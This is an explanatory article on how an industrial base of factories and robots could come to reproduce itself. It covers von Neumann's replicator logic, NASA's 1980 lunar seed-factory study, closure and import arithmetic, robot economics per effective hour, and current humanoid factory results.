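# Robots that build robots: how an industrial base could come to reproduce itself, and what a million humanoid workers would change

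## What it means for machines to build their own supply chain

A self-replicating industrial base is a set of factories, mines, power plants and robots that together can make more of everything in the set without human labour. No such base exists. Today's steel mills, machine-tool builders and power stations already supply most of what is needed to build the next ones, but people work at every stage. Whether machines could take over all of that work, and how fast the base would then grow, are old theoretical questions that progress in AI has made practical.

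### Assembly and replication

The implications of "robots build robots" depend on what people mean by it. A robot arm that bolts finished motors, batteries and circuit boards into another robot is doing assembly. It relies on suppliers to wind the motors, refine the lithium and etch the chips, and assembly stops if their deliveries do.

For an industrial base to replicate itself, its machines must also make the parts they assemble. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, outlines the supply chain in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (revised 2026): steel takes iron ore, coal and electricity; machinery takes steel, electronics and plastics; and a factory takes concrete, steel and machinery. These dependencies form loops, because a steel mill is itself a factory full of machinery. A self-replicating base has to close all of these loops, for drill bits, lubricants and power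 cables as well as for robots. A production system's closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that it can supply for itself. Whatever it must still get from outside are its imported parts.

A single robot will probably never be able to make a copy of itself alone. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes an array of machines spread over many factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. The array as a whole can reproduce the machines in it, provided it contains a machine for every job. An excavator, for example, contributes by digging foundations or the ore that is needed further along the chain.

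Most of those machines need not look human. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects an automated economy to rely mainly on factory arms, self-driving cranes and excavators, and wheeled or other mobile manipulators, some small and some very large.

### Why the discussion starts with humanoids

A humanoid robot has roughly a human's shape and reach and is meant to use workplaces and tools built for people. Existing stairs, workbenches, hand tools and driver's cabs suit a two-handed body of about human size, so a robot of that shape could take over a job without anyone rebuilding the workplace. Forethought expects many early robots to be humanoid for this reason. It also expects large efficiency gains later, once designers no longer have to keep equipment compatible with the human body.

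Some people in the industry would skip the humanoid stage. *Elon Musk's robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet*, a December 2026 CNN story on KSL, quotes RJ Scaringe, who runs the electric-vehicle maker Rivian and chairs Mind Robotics, which builds factory robots without legs. Scaringe objects to the cost of humanoids. Each degree of freedom, or independent way a joint can move, needs a motor, an actuator, a gearbox and a motor drive. (An actuator is the unit that moves a joint. The term usually includes the motor, gearing and sensors, though Scaringe lists some of these separately.) Legs and a flexible spine add many degrees of freedom, and on a flat factory floor wheels do the same job with fewer.

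Scaringe is selling the alternative, so his view calls for some caution. But even Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing the Optimus humanoid, has conceded that a robotic hand is very hard to build. It has to be soft enough to handle delicate objects and tough enough to survive constant use without damage to its sensors.

The disagreement is mostly about existing factories, where a humanoid's extra joints cost money but so does rebuilding the workplace. An industrial base that replicates itself would soon consist largely of new factories, which don't have to be laid out for human bodies. Binder notes that a tool no person will hold needs no grip or trigger and can be attached directly to the end of a robot arm. Humanoids therefore matter most in the seed, the first set of machines from which a self-replicating system grows.

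### Von Neumann's constructor

The theory of machine replication is older than the industrial robot. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out its logic in the late 1940s and presented a compact version in a 1948 lecture, *The general and logical theory of automata*.

Von Neumann had to deal with two apparent obstacles. The first is that a machine that makes another machine seems to need a full description of its product as well as the equipment to carry that description out. It should therefore be more complicated than the thing it makes, and each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. The second is an infinite regress. If a machine carries a complete description of itself, that description would seem to have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

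The design that avoids both has a constructor (A), which builds any machine whose instructions it receives; a copier (B), which duplicates any set of instructions; and a controller (C), which runs the other two in turn. To these von Neumann added a set of instructions, I, that describes A, B and C but does not describe itself. Replication then takes three steps:

1. C starts A, which follows the instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
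2. C starts B, which copies the instructions without interpreting them.
3. C inserts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

The result is A + B + C with its own copy of I, identical to the original and able to replicate again. This avoids the regress because the machine uses the same instructions in two ways: A carries them out, while B copies them without interpreting them. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, identify this double use as the key to avoiding the paradox. They add that biologists later found much the same arrangement in living cells, where one set of molecules reads DNA to build proteins and another copies it for the next cell.

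To be useful, the design only needs instructions that also describe some other machine, F. The system then builds F as well as a copy of itself. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, calls this a maker-replicator, meaning a general-purpose manufacturing machine that can also reproduce. An industrial base would have to be of this type, since people want it to produce houses and vehicles, not just copies of itself.

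Von Neumann worked out the logic of machine self-replication but left out most of the engineering. His machine floats in a reservoir with an abundant stock of about a dozen kinds of elementary parts, so it never has to make any. *From Idea to Reality* points out that the design also doesn't deal with energy or repair. Von Neumann warned in 1949 that if the parts are too large and capable, "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". For a robot factory, self-replication is a short assembly job if the parts are finished arms, hands and computers, but it takes something close to a whole industrial economy if the factory starts from ore, sand and crude oil. The supply chain provides the parts that von Neumann assumed were already there. Later designers, most famously in a 1980 NASA study of a lunar factory, tried to work out how machines might provide those parts themselves.

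### Why the idea has come back

Musk claimed in February 2026 that Optimus would become the world's first "Von Neumann machine", according to The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026). No robot can be one by itself in the full sense, because the system that reproduces itself would also have to include Tesla's suppliers and their suppliers in turn.

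Binder's more careful explanation for the revival is that AI may give industrial machines the ability to see and think, which they have lacked. Robot arms have been stronger and more precise than people for over half a century, but engineers had to program every motion in advance at great expense. Machines can do far more when a person steers them from a distance. Remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through them today. But a human operator for every machine saves no labour, so the method has been worthwhile only where a person could not be present. An AI that could take the operator's place would change that. Researchers now train such systems on recordings of people steering robots, and the trained systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

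A robot that can do laundry is still far from being able to fit a precision gearbox. Binder's examples show that the hardware is good enough for many skilled jobs when a person controls it, but not how soon an AI will control it equally well. There are reasons to expect AI's physical skills to lag behind its mental ones. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it is easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at walking and grasping. Forethought also expects machines to take over mental work first, partly because data on physical tasks are expensive to collect.

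The end point of this process is full automation, in which machines do every task in production, physical and mental. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) links the full automation of production to self-replicating machines. If no task in production needs a person, then no task in making machines needs one either. The paper separates this from the automation of research, which would let machines improve themselves. An industrial base could keep replicating even if its designs never changed.

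Production can also be fully automated without automating many other kinds of human work. Binder observes that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters does not affect how fast machines can make more machines.

### The arithmetic of doubling

Replication matters economically because growth is now limited by the supply of workers. A country can build more factories, but it cannot manufacture people to staff them. If robots can do those jobs and the factories can make the robots, the supply of workers no longer limits growth, and output can be used to build more capacity.

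The usual measure of such growth is the doubling time, the time it takes for a quantity, such as the number of robots or total physical output, to double. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, or about a thousand, so 1,000 robots would become about a million after ten doublings and about a billion after twenty. Reaching a million would take ten years if each doubling took one year, and seventy years if each took seven.

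A stock of robots keeps doubling at a steady pace only if the robots also build more robot plants, and if the mines, mills and power stations behind those plants expand in step. A single plant that makes 100,000 robots a year adds the same number every year, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. If none of the robots wear out, the stock grows from 100,000 to 200,000 in one year but takes ten years to grow from one million to two million. A supplier that cannot expand will sooner or later hold back everything that depends on it, so estimates of the doubling time have to cover the whole industrial base. Forethought and Binder both estimate roughly a year for a fully automated base, on assumptions that need close inspection.

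### How many robots there are now

The world had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That was 9% more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years before. Factories installed over 600,000 robots during the year, 59% of them in China.

At a steady 9% a year, the stock of robots doubles in about eight years. A 9% rise to 5 million means a net gain of roughly 410,000, so nearly 200,000 of the 600,000 or so robots that factories installed replaced old ones leaving service. A self-replicating base would also have to replace what wears out before it could grow. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which is healthy growth for an industry but far slower than doubling every year.

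The count of 5 million follows the international standard definition cited in the federation's *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways*, which covers any automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes. A welding arm that repeats one motion all day meets that definition, so the 5 million are not a workforce ready to run a supply chain.

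The federation counts professional service robots separately. Companies shipped almost 250,000 of them in 2025, up 24%, and transport and logistics was the largest use, according to its *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). Humanoids are at an earlier stage. KSL reports that in December 2026 Musk told Tesla shareholders to expect a "very useful robot", made at scale, in roughly the last quarter of 2027.

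### The steps to a self-replicating base

Getting from this robot population to a base that reproduces itself requires several things, each of which leans on the ones before it:

1. An account of closure: which parts, materials, energy and instructions the system can supply for itself, and which it still has to import.
2. A robot that can do a factory worker's job, reliably and at a useful speed.
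3. Production of such robots in volume.
4. Robots in the robot factory itself, doing the work that its human staff do now.
5. Automated suppliers, including the makers of precision parts, magnets, machine tools and chips.
6. Expansion of the whole set together, with enough of its output going back into new mines, power plants and factories to keep it doubling, and from a starting point in today's economy, which makes plenty of consumer goods and very few autonomous robots.

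## How to measure how much of itself a production system can make

Almost any machine can reproduce itself if its surroundings supply enough of the copy. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, gives the example of a working robot beside a row of robots that are each complete except for one fuse. The working robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts up and can do the same for the next. An outside factory made nearly all of each new robot. Closure measures how much of the copy the system itself supplied.

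### Kinds of closure

The study asked whether a system's output covers everything that the system consists of and uses up. It divided the question into matter, energy and information, and matter divides again into materials and parts:

- Materials closure means that the system can extract and refine every metal, plastic and chemical it needs.
- Parts closure means that it can make every component. To test this, imagine taking the whole factory apart, down to the screws, and checking each item against what the factory can produce.
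- Energy closure means that it can generate enough power, in the right form, to run its own construction.
- Information closure means that it can direct all of this work without outside control.

A system with full closure still takes in sunlight and ore from its surroundings, but it gathers them itself.

The world's industry already has parts closure, since other machines in the same economy made every machine in it. Its main import is human labour. A single company also has to buy most of its parts and materials from others. A closure figure therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary, and it means little unless that boundary is stated.

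To copy itself, a production system must be able to make every kind of part it contains, make enough of each kind, and make them fast enough. A plant with a bearing grinder may be able to make every type of bearing a copy needs. If it has only enough bearing steel for half of them, it fails on quantity. If it has enough steel but the grinder would need ten years to make them all, it fails on speed, and the plant's oldest machines may wear out before the copy is ready.

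If a production system can't make one of its parts, engineers can add a machine that does, but that machine has parts of its own. Suppose a design starts with N kinds of part, and the equipment for making each kind adds an average of m new kinds. Those need equipment too, so the total is N(1 + m + m² + …). When m is below 1, the total is N/(1 − m), so a design with 1,000 kinds of part and m = 0.5 ends up with 2,000. When m is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. In practice m falls as the system grows, because a lathe bought to make one shaft can make thousands of others. NASA concluded that full closure was possible in principle but that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

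### The 100-ton lunar factory

The study owed its interest in replication largely to Robert Frosch, then the head of the space agency. Freitas and Merkle recount that its leaders had planned to avoid the controversial subject of fully self-replicating systems. Frosch pressed them to take it up, and in the third week four of the 65 participants broke away to form their own team. (Robert Freitas was one of the four and edited the final report, so this is partly an insider's account.)

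The idea was attractive because of a calculation a working group had made the year before. The group had considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of equipment. An ordinary factory of that size would take 6,000 years, but one that first made more factories would take less than 20.

The team's main design was a "seed" of 100 tons, roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. Over its first year on the Moon, it would unpack itself into a disc 120 metres across. Paving robots would melt the soil into a floor of basalt slabs, and mining robots would dig around the edge and carry soil to a chemical plant. The plant would extract the useful elements, partly by dissolving minerals in hydrofluoric acid. A casting robot would make moulds and pour most of the parts in aluminium, and a laser would finish those that needed precision. Other robots would assemble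 the parts into machines. A canopy of solar cells would supply the power. After the first year, the factory was supposed to produce 100 tons of its own components annually, enough for one complete copy.

| Subsystem | Estimated mass (tons) |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
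| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Warehouse and transport vehicles | 2 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Fixed assembly robots | 0.1–1.2 |
| Total | 63–146 |

The ranges show how rough the design was. The high estimate for parts fabrication is about 150 times the low one. The low total also includes no mass for the equipment that makes electronics, which is listed as 3 tons in the mass estimates and 7 tons in an appendix. NASA called the figures crude estimates and presented the design as a proof of principle.

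The case for materials closure was the most careful part of the work. For each element, the team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory must process for each kilogram of machinery:

R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the finished machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction the plant recovers, which the team assumed to be 0.93. Lunar soil is about 0.01% carbon, so if the machinery is 0.1% carbon, R for carbon is about 10. A plant that extracts all its elements in sequence from the same soil only has to process enough soil for the element with the highest R.

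The amount of soil needed for full closure depended heavily on how many elements the machines used. The mix of 84 elements that American industry consumed in the 1970s required 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. A simpler list of 28 elements required 1,631. The lunar factory, which its designers had pared down to 18 elements, required 45.

All three lists reached 90% closure with 2 to 14 kilograms of soil, so nearly all the digging was for the last 10%. In a conference paper on the same design, Freitas and Zachary (1981) concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90–95% and bring the rest from Earth.

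Even the simplified factory had little hydrogen to spare. At the planned 40 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, a year's digging would yield at most 200 kilograms of it. The chemical plant needed all of that for water, ammonia, acids and other process chemicals, with 5% set aside for losses. A major leak could have put the whole system at risk.

The case for parts closure was much weaker. A proper demonstration would have listed every part in the factory and shown how the factory would make it, which the team thought would take tens of thousands of hours. The team instead argued that lunar machines would use the same families of parts as machines on Earth, such as bolts, shafts, springs, pipes and wire, and that the factory's casting and laser equipment could make each family. It guessed that an average part would weigh 0.1 kilograms, so the seed would contain about a million parts,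 of perhaps 1,000 kinds. To copy them all in a year, the casting robot would have to shape a mould every 30 seconds.

The team also cited a more abstract argument that a finite set of machines can make all existing machines, because those machines contain a finite number of kinds of parts. This is true but doesn't help much with a 100-ton design, since the finite set could be as large as the world economy.

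The study reported that 90–96% closure was attainable, but this range came from earlier studies of non-replicating space factories. The remaining 4–10% were "vitamin parts", light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The target for the lunar factory itself was 100%, including its chips, although the team accepted that importing vitamin parts might be more practical in the near term. The team also allowed for control from Earth, where people would steer the machines or supervise the computers that did.

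To test the idea, the team proposed four steps of increasing difficulty:

1. A robot assembles a copy of itself from finished parts and subassemblies, copies its program into the new robot and switches it on. The new robot then has to build another, which the team called the Fertility Test.
2. The robot also assembles something useful.
3. It receives only metal bars, ingots and sheets, so the system must make all the parts, including those of the machines that make parts.
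4. It receives only ore and soil.

The team estimated that a first demonstration, in which robots would assemble other robots from subassemblies, would take about five years and cost $5–50 million in 1980 dollars. According to Freitas and Merkle, the agency's new leadership chose not to fund the plan.

### What a ton of imports can support

Partial closure can still be very useful. If a system makes a share c of its mass itself, then each new ton of machinery needs 1 − c tons of imports. One imported ton therefore supports

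1 / (1 − c)

tons of new machinery. At 50% closure that is 2 tons, at 90% it is 10, and at 99% it is 100. The gain from 90% to 99% looks small as a percentage but cuts the import bill by nine-tenths.

The tonnage of imports still grows as fast as the system does. Ten doublings would turn 100 tons of machinery into about 102,000 tons. At 99% closure, that growth would require about 1,000 tons of imports, half of them in the final doubling.

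Mass is the right measure for a lunar factory because rockets charge by the kilogram. On Earth, a buyer cares more about price, and the parts that are hardest to make tend to be expensive for their weight. Suppose imported parts are worth k times as much per kilogram as the parts that the system makes itself. Closure by value is then

v = c / (c + k(1 − c))

and each dollar of imports supports 1/(1 − v) dollars of machinery. The table uses k = 100, an illustrative figure.

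| Closure by mass | New machinery per imported ton | Closure by value | New machinery per imported dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 tons | 1% | $1.01 |
| 90% | 10 tons | 8% | $1.09 |
| 99% | 100 tons | 50% | $1.99 |

A system that makes 99% of its own mass can thus still spend half the value of each new machine on parts from outside suppliers. A company that has to pay those suppliers would look at the third column rather than the first, which makes the achievement sound larger.

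Price can also understate a part's importance. A ten-ton machine tool might need only ten grams of imported chips for its controller, or one-millionth of its mass. A kilogram of chips is then enough for 100 machine tools, but without it the factory has 1,000 tons of castings, motors and wiring and no working machine tools. Output can't exceed the supply of the scarcest necessary part, however cheap that part is or however much steel the system makes. Whoever supplies the part can therefore control the growth of everything that depends on it.

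### Attempts to raise closure

The tools in a machine shop can make most of the parts of other tools. W. E. Bradley wrote a note on this for the NASA report after hearing a member of the agency's advisory council ask why engineers did not simply program a lathe to make another lathe. Bradley replied that a lathe also needs a motor, a supply of cutting bits and a machine to grind them. A whole shop comes closer to reproducing itself. Bradley had visited a manufacturer in Muncy, Pennsylvania, that had a foundry, a machine shop, design offices and a repair shop for its own tools, and he thought the complex could nearly duplicate itself with human help.

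Bradley proposed standardising the parts of such a shop and proving that human operators could replicate it. Mobile robots, which Bradley called "factons", would then replace the operators, moving work between machines, adjusting the tools and assembling the finished parts. The shop would still import computer chips, steel stock, abrasives and some of its power equipment. Bradley described this work as incomplete, and it remained a sketch.

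A shop can often raise its closure by using simpler parts, but these usually perform worse. Commercial shops cut steel with carbide bits, which require special materials and processes to make. A shop could instead make its own bits from hardened steel, as machinists did a century ago, and soften, recut and reharden them when they wear down. Steel bits cut more slowly and wear out sooner, so the shop would import less but take longer to copy itself.

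The RepRap project, which the engineer Adrian Bowyer began at the University of Bath in 2005, put part of the idea into practice. Bowyer wanted to make a cheap 3D printer that could print parts for more printers. By 2008 one of the machines had printed the plastic parts for a copy, but its builders still had to buy the metal rods and the most demanding parts, such as the motors and electronics, and assemble the copy themselves. RepRap designs spread widely among hobbyists, who could print the brackets for a friend's printer.

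Alex Ellery, a space roboticist at Carleton University in Canada, focuses on those demanding parts. Nearly every automated machine contains motors and electronics, so a system that could make both from local materials would be much closer to making the rest. Ellery has worked on 3D-printed electric motors and has proposed using vacuum tubes instead of chips on the Moon, because tubes can be made in much simpler factories. His work has produced motor components and designs, but no machine that makes a complete copy of itself. Vacuum tubes are vastly bulkier than transistors, so they might run a simple controller but could not replace the processors that a modern robot's AI depends on.

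In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) plan to start with low closure and raise it in stages. Their first shipment to the Moon weighs 7.7 tons and includes excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people steer from Earth. This equipment cannot copy itself, but it can build a cruder second generation, which weighs 2.5 times as much for the same capacity because the first alloys are poor. Later generations improve on it.

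Imports shrink from complete machines to boxes of electronics and then to bare chips. The third generation gets 90% of its electronics from the Moon, the fourth 95%, the fifth 99% and the sixth 100%. The plan can also get hydrogen, which was scarce in the 1980 design, from ice at the lunar poles.

In the slower of Metzger and colleagues' two main scenarios, 12 tons of equipment launched to the Moon grow into 156 tons of industry with 60 humanoid robots. In the faster one, 41 tons grow into as much as 40,000 tons with 100,000 robots. These gains depend on eventually making chips on the Moon. When the team modeled importing chips forever, the launched mass kept rising exponentially, and within a few decades the chips alone became too expensive to send.

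These results come from a spreadsheet model, which leaves out the cost of developing the technology and of employing the operators on Earth. Its main scenarios also assume that each printer lays down 0.5 kilograms of material an hour, whereas the commercial printers of the time managed 0.10–0.15. At the commercial speeds, a generation could take as long as ten years to build the next, so the plan would probably have to use casting and other faster methods too.

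The plan's biggest assumption is that robots on the Moon will be able to build lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns on chips. The plan can't reach full closure otherwise. Metzger and colleagues expect that, after another couple of decades of progress, robots will build the machines there "as easily as human workers build them on Earth".

### A checklist for claims that robots build robots

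Someone who claims that robots are building robots should be able to answer five questions:

1. Which tasks do the robots do? Moving boxes between workstations and fitting a gearbox are both work in a robot factory, but they are not equally hard to automate. The most useful figure is the share of all labour hours that robots have taken over. Hours that people spend steering robots from another room still count as human labour.
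2. Which parts does the system make? A good answer gives the share by mass and by value, and says whether production starts from finished modules, single components, metal stock or ore. Robot factories that use robots for final assembly are still at the first of these levels.
3. Who maintains the machines? Tools go blunt, grippers tear and sensors drift out of adjustment. A plant that runs unattended overnight may still depend on the technicians who arrive in the morning.
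4. Who builds the next factory? Steady doubling requires new plants, with their buildings, machine tools and power supply. Each new plant should then be able to build another, as in the Fertility Test.
5. What still comes from outside? The list should include energy, software, spare parts and human decisions as well as components. It helps to ask how long production would continue if each delivery stopped, and how long the system would need to make a replacement.

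## Getting a robot to do a factory worker's job

A robot replaces a factory worker when it turns out the same work for less money and needs little help from people. Five measurements show how close it comes:

- Speed is the rate at which it works compared with a trained person.
- The success rate is the share of attempts that end in acceptable work. Small shortfalls add up. A robot that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a ten-step job without a mistake only 82% of the time.
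- Hours between failures measure how long it runs before a part breaks or the software crashes.
- Learning time covers everything between choosing a new task and doing it reliably, including data collection, training and testing.
- The intervention rate is how often a person must step in. It limits how many robots one person can look after.

Learning time matters less when many robots do the same job, because engineers can copy the trained software to all of them. It matters a lot for rare jobs, such as repairing one particular machine.

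### Effective hours and what they cost

A robot can work nights and weekends, so a slow one may still get through more work than a person. Its effective hours count the hours a person would need to do the same work:

effective hours per year = 8,760 × uptime × speed

Uptime is the share of the year's 8,760 hours that the robot spends working. Speed is its rate of acceptable output relative to a person's, so failed attempts lower it.

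A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. A robot with 80% uptime can do the same amount of work in a year at 29% of human speed. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, found that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. At that uptime, a robot three times slower would do slightly more than one full-time job, and one ten times slower would do about a third of a job.

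The Chinese robot maker AgiBot proposed a similar measure, called Worken, in October 2026. 温 (2026) reported from the launch, in *机器人也有“考核标准”了 智元发布首个“工时KPI”Worken*, that it multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work autonomously and by their relative output. Time under remote control doesn't count, which makes the measure harder to inflate. A buyer would still want to know what baseline AgiBot uses for relative output.

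A robot's cost per effective hour is its yearly cost divided by its effective hours that year. Binder gives a simple version in which a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Binder assumes human speed and no downtime, and leaves out maintenance, power and supervision.

Suppose instead that the robot lasts three years, has 80% uptime and works at half a person's speed. It then delivers 3,504 effective hours a year. These figures and the others below are illustrative.

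| Yearly cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $30,000 spread over three years | $10,000 |
| Maintenance | 20% of the purchase price | $6,000 |
| Power | 0.5 kilowatts at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour | $350 |
| Supervision | One person at $30 an hour for every ten robots | $21,024 |
| Total | | $37,374 |

The robot would cost $10.67 per effective hour and pay for itself in about 20 weeks. It would be much cheaper than a worker who costs $30 an hour, but more expensive than one who costs $8.

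Supervision is the biggest item, although each robot gets only a tenth of a person's attention. Its cost per effective hour is

w / (n × s)

where w is the supervisor's hourly wage, n is the number of robots per supervisor and s is the robots' speed. Running the robots for longer doesn't reduce it. If four robots work at quarter speed under one supervisor, supervision alone costs as much as employing a person to do the job.

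| Uptime | Speed | Robots per supervisor | Effective hours a year | Cost per effective hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 50 | 7,008 | $3 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 10 | 3,504 | $11 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 10 | 1,314 | $18 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 10 | 1,752 | $21 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 2 | 1,752 | $69 |

The success rate largely determines how many robots one person can supervise. Suppose a robot attempts a task every 30 seconds and a person needs two minutes to sort out each failure. At 98% success, the robot fails 2.4 times an hour, so one person could supervise at most 12 such robots. At 90%, it fails 12 times an hour, and the limit falls to two. Robots that can detect a mistake and try again need less help.

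A humanoid also has to compete with cheaper machines. Ben Armstrong, who runs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, has said that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler automation can do many repetitive jobs for less (Carscoops, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, 2026).

### How robots learn to move

Engineers now combine several methods to control a general-purpose robot. The most common way to teach hand movements is learning from demonstration. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the robot's camera images and joint movements. A neural network then learns to produce similar movements in response to similar images. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who describes the usual routine as recording an activity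 of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times.

Collecting these recordings is slow. At a training centre in Liuzhou, in southern China, a dozen people use headsets and handheld controllers to guide humanoids through jobs such as sorting crates and packaging noodles. A novice may need 300 attempts to get one usable movement, and an experienced trainer may need 50, according to Reuters reporters who visited the centre (*China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job*, 2026).

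To get more out of scarce data, most leading developers now start with a foundation model, a large neural network trained on a broad mix of material and then adapted to particular tasks. Rivière and Denain describe a Toyota Research Institute test that compared such a model with models trained on a single task each. Across 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, the general model did as well as the single-task models or better on nearly every task.

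Variety in the training data seems to help most when a robot meets something new. Physical Intelligence, an American company that builds robot foundation models, tested this in 2025 by leaving out parts of the training data for its π0.5 model. In unfamiliar conditions, the model trained on all the data followed 94% of its instructions, while a version trained without the recordings from other robots in many different homes followed 33%.

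Developers also want to use recordings of people doing ordinary tasks, which are much easier to collect than recordings of robots. *Project Go-Big* describes how the California company Figure trained a humanoid to navigate using only video of people. In September 2026 Figure tested a newer model, Helix 2.5, on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that were new to the robots. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version that had not been trained on Figure's data about human behaviour.

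Engineers mostly use reinforcement learning in simulation to teach robots to walk and balance. The software tries out movements on a simulated robot, receives a reward when they work, and gradually shifts towards those that earn more. A simulation can run faster than real time, and a fall damages no hardware. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes training the company's whole-body controller in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. The environments varied at random, so the controller had to learn movements that would also work on a real robot, whose weight and friction never quite match the simulation.

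Training in simulation has worked very well for running. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, the Tiangong humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58, according to Gasgoo's *Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter Factories?* (2026). Factory work depends much more on handling objects, and a simulator is of little use for that unless it models contact, slip and bending accurately.

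Language models plan the work that these controllers carry out. They can break a request into steps, work out where an object belongs and keep track of what is left to do. Figure has used OpenAI's models this way, and Musk has said that Grok, his AI company's language model, will coordinate Optimus robots. A good planner can identify fitting a cable as the next step, but the robot still needs a controller that can get the plug into the socket.

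### The best results so far

Factories, many of them in China, have begun to report results from real production lines. The table combines figures from Rivière and Denain's review, tests by the developers, and two news reports, Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) and Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026). A dash marks a missing figure.

| Task | Setting | Success rate | Speed against a person | Source |
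|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging connectors into battery packs (CATL) | Production line | 99% | About equal | Rivière and Denain |
| Picking and stowing mixed goods (Amazon's Vulcan arm) | Warehouse | Over 99% | Nearly equal | Rivière and Denain |
| Fitting self-tapping nuts (Xiaomi) | Car plant | 98% | – | Gasgoo |
| Sorting console covers and folding bins (Xiaomi) | Car plant | 90% | – | Gasgoo |
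| Electronics manufacturing (PIABOT's G2) | Eight-hour trial | No errors in 2,283 tasks | – | Xinhua |
| Tapping holes in seat-belt parts (PIABOT's G2) | Production line | – | Up to 1.4 times as fast | Xinhua |
| Separating pieces of fabric (Aitu) | Garment factory trials | 97% | – | Xinhua |
| Sorting packages (Figure) | One-hour uncut demonstration | 95% | A quarter | Rivière and Denain |
| Inserting rigid plugs such as USB and HDMI | Laboratory | 100% | 27 seconds per plug | Rivière and Denain |
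| Threading shoelaces (ByteDance) | Laboratory | 83% | A fifth | Rivière and Denain |
| Household tasks (Figure's Helix 2.5) | 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% | – | Salvador |

The best machines are close to human performance on single, well-defined tasks. CATL's result is the most impressive for manufacturing, because its connectors hang from flexible cables that twist and sag. But most of these figures come from companies with robots to sell or promote, and nearly all describe one task in one place. Aitu's 97%, for instance, applies to one fabric and one type of garment. Aitu estimates a payback time of about 18 months, which is much longer than Binder's six weeks but short enough to interest a factory.

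Short trials also provide little information about rare failures. By a common statistical rule, the highest plausible failure rate after a run without errors is about 3 divided by the number of attempts. For the G2's 2,283 tasks, that is about one failure in 760. The robot did about 285 tasks an hour, so even with a perfect shift, its true failure rate could be as high as one every two hours and forty minutes on average.

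The longest documented deployment of a humanoid in a factory is better evidence of endurance. Figure's second-generation robot worked ten-hour shifts at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, for 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 parts, according to Sacra's *Figure's Deployment Data Flywheel*. The electronics in its forearms and wrists were a weak spot, and Figure redesigned them for the next model. Sacra's *figure ai* reports that BMW has since taken 40 of the new robots. In August 2026, Ulrich Wieland, a BMW logistics executive, still described the company's humanoids as slower than people.

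Robots do much worse when a job has many different steps. When Rivière and Denain published their review in February 2026, no robot had tried to connect all the cables inside a PC case. In the best attempt at assembling flat-pack furniture, a robot at Berkeley positioned one kind of plank while a person drove the screws. Physical Intelligence's robots averaged about 52% on a set of difficult household tasks, with less than nine hours of task-specific data for most of them. Building a machine out of varied parts is more like these jobs than like sorting packages.

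Sales figures fit this pattern. Companies shipped over 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to a Counterpoint Research count that Gasgoo cites. A third went to entertainment, while 12.8% went to manufacturing and 4.9% to warehousing and logistics, or around 3,900 robots for these last two categories combined.

### Optimus and its Chinese rivals

Tesla's Optimus has had trouble with its hands and its learning. In September 2026, The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported that the company was struggling to manufacture the robot reliably, even as it raised production to several hundred a week. The hands were fragile and hard to assemble. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarises the report as saying that Tesla kept most of the robots for testing, training and data collection,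 and that those in its factories did specific tasks programmed by engineers, in tightly controlled, supervised areas.

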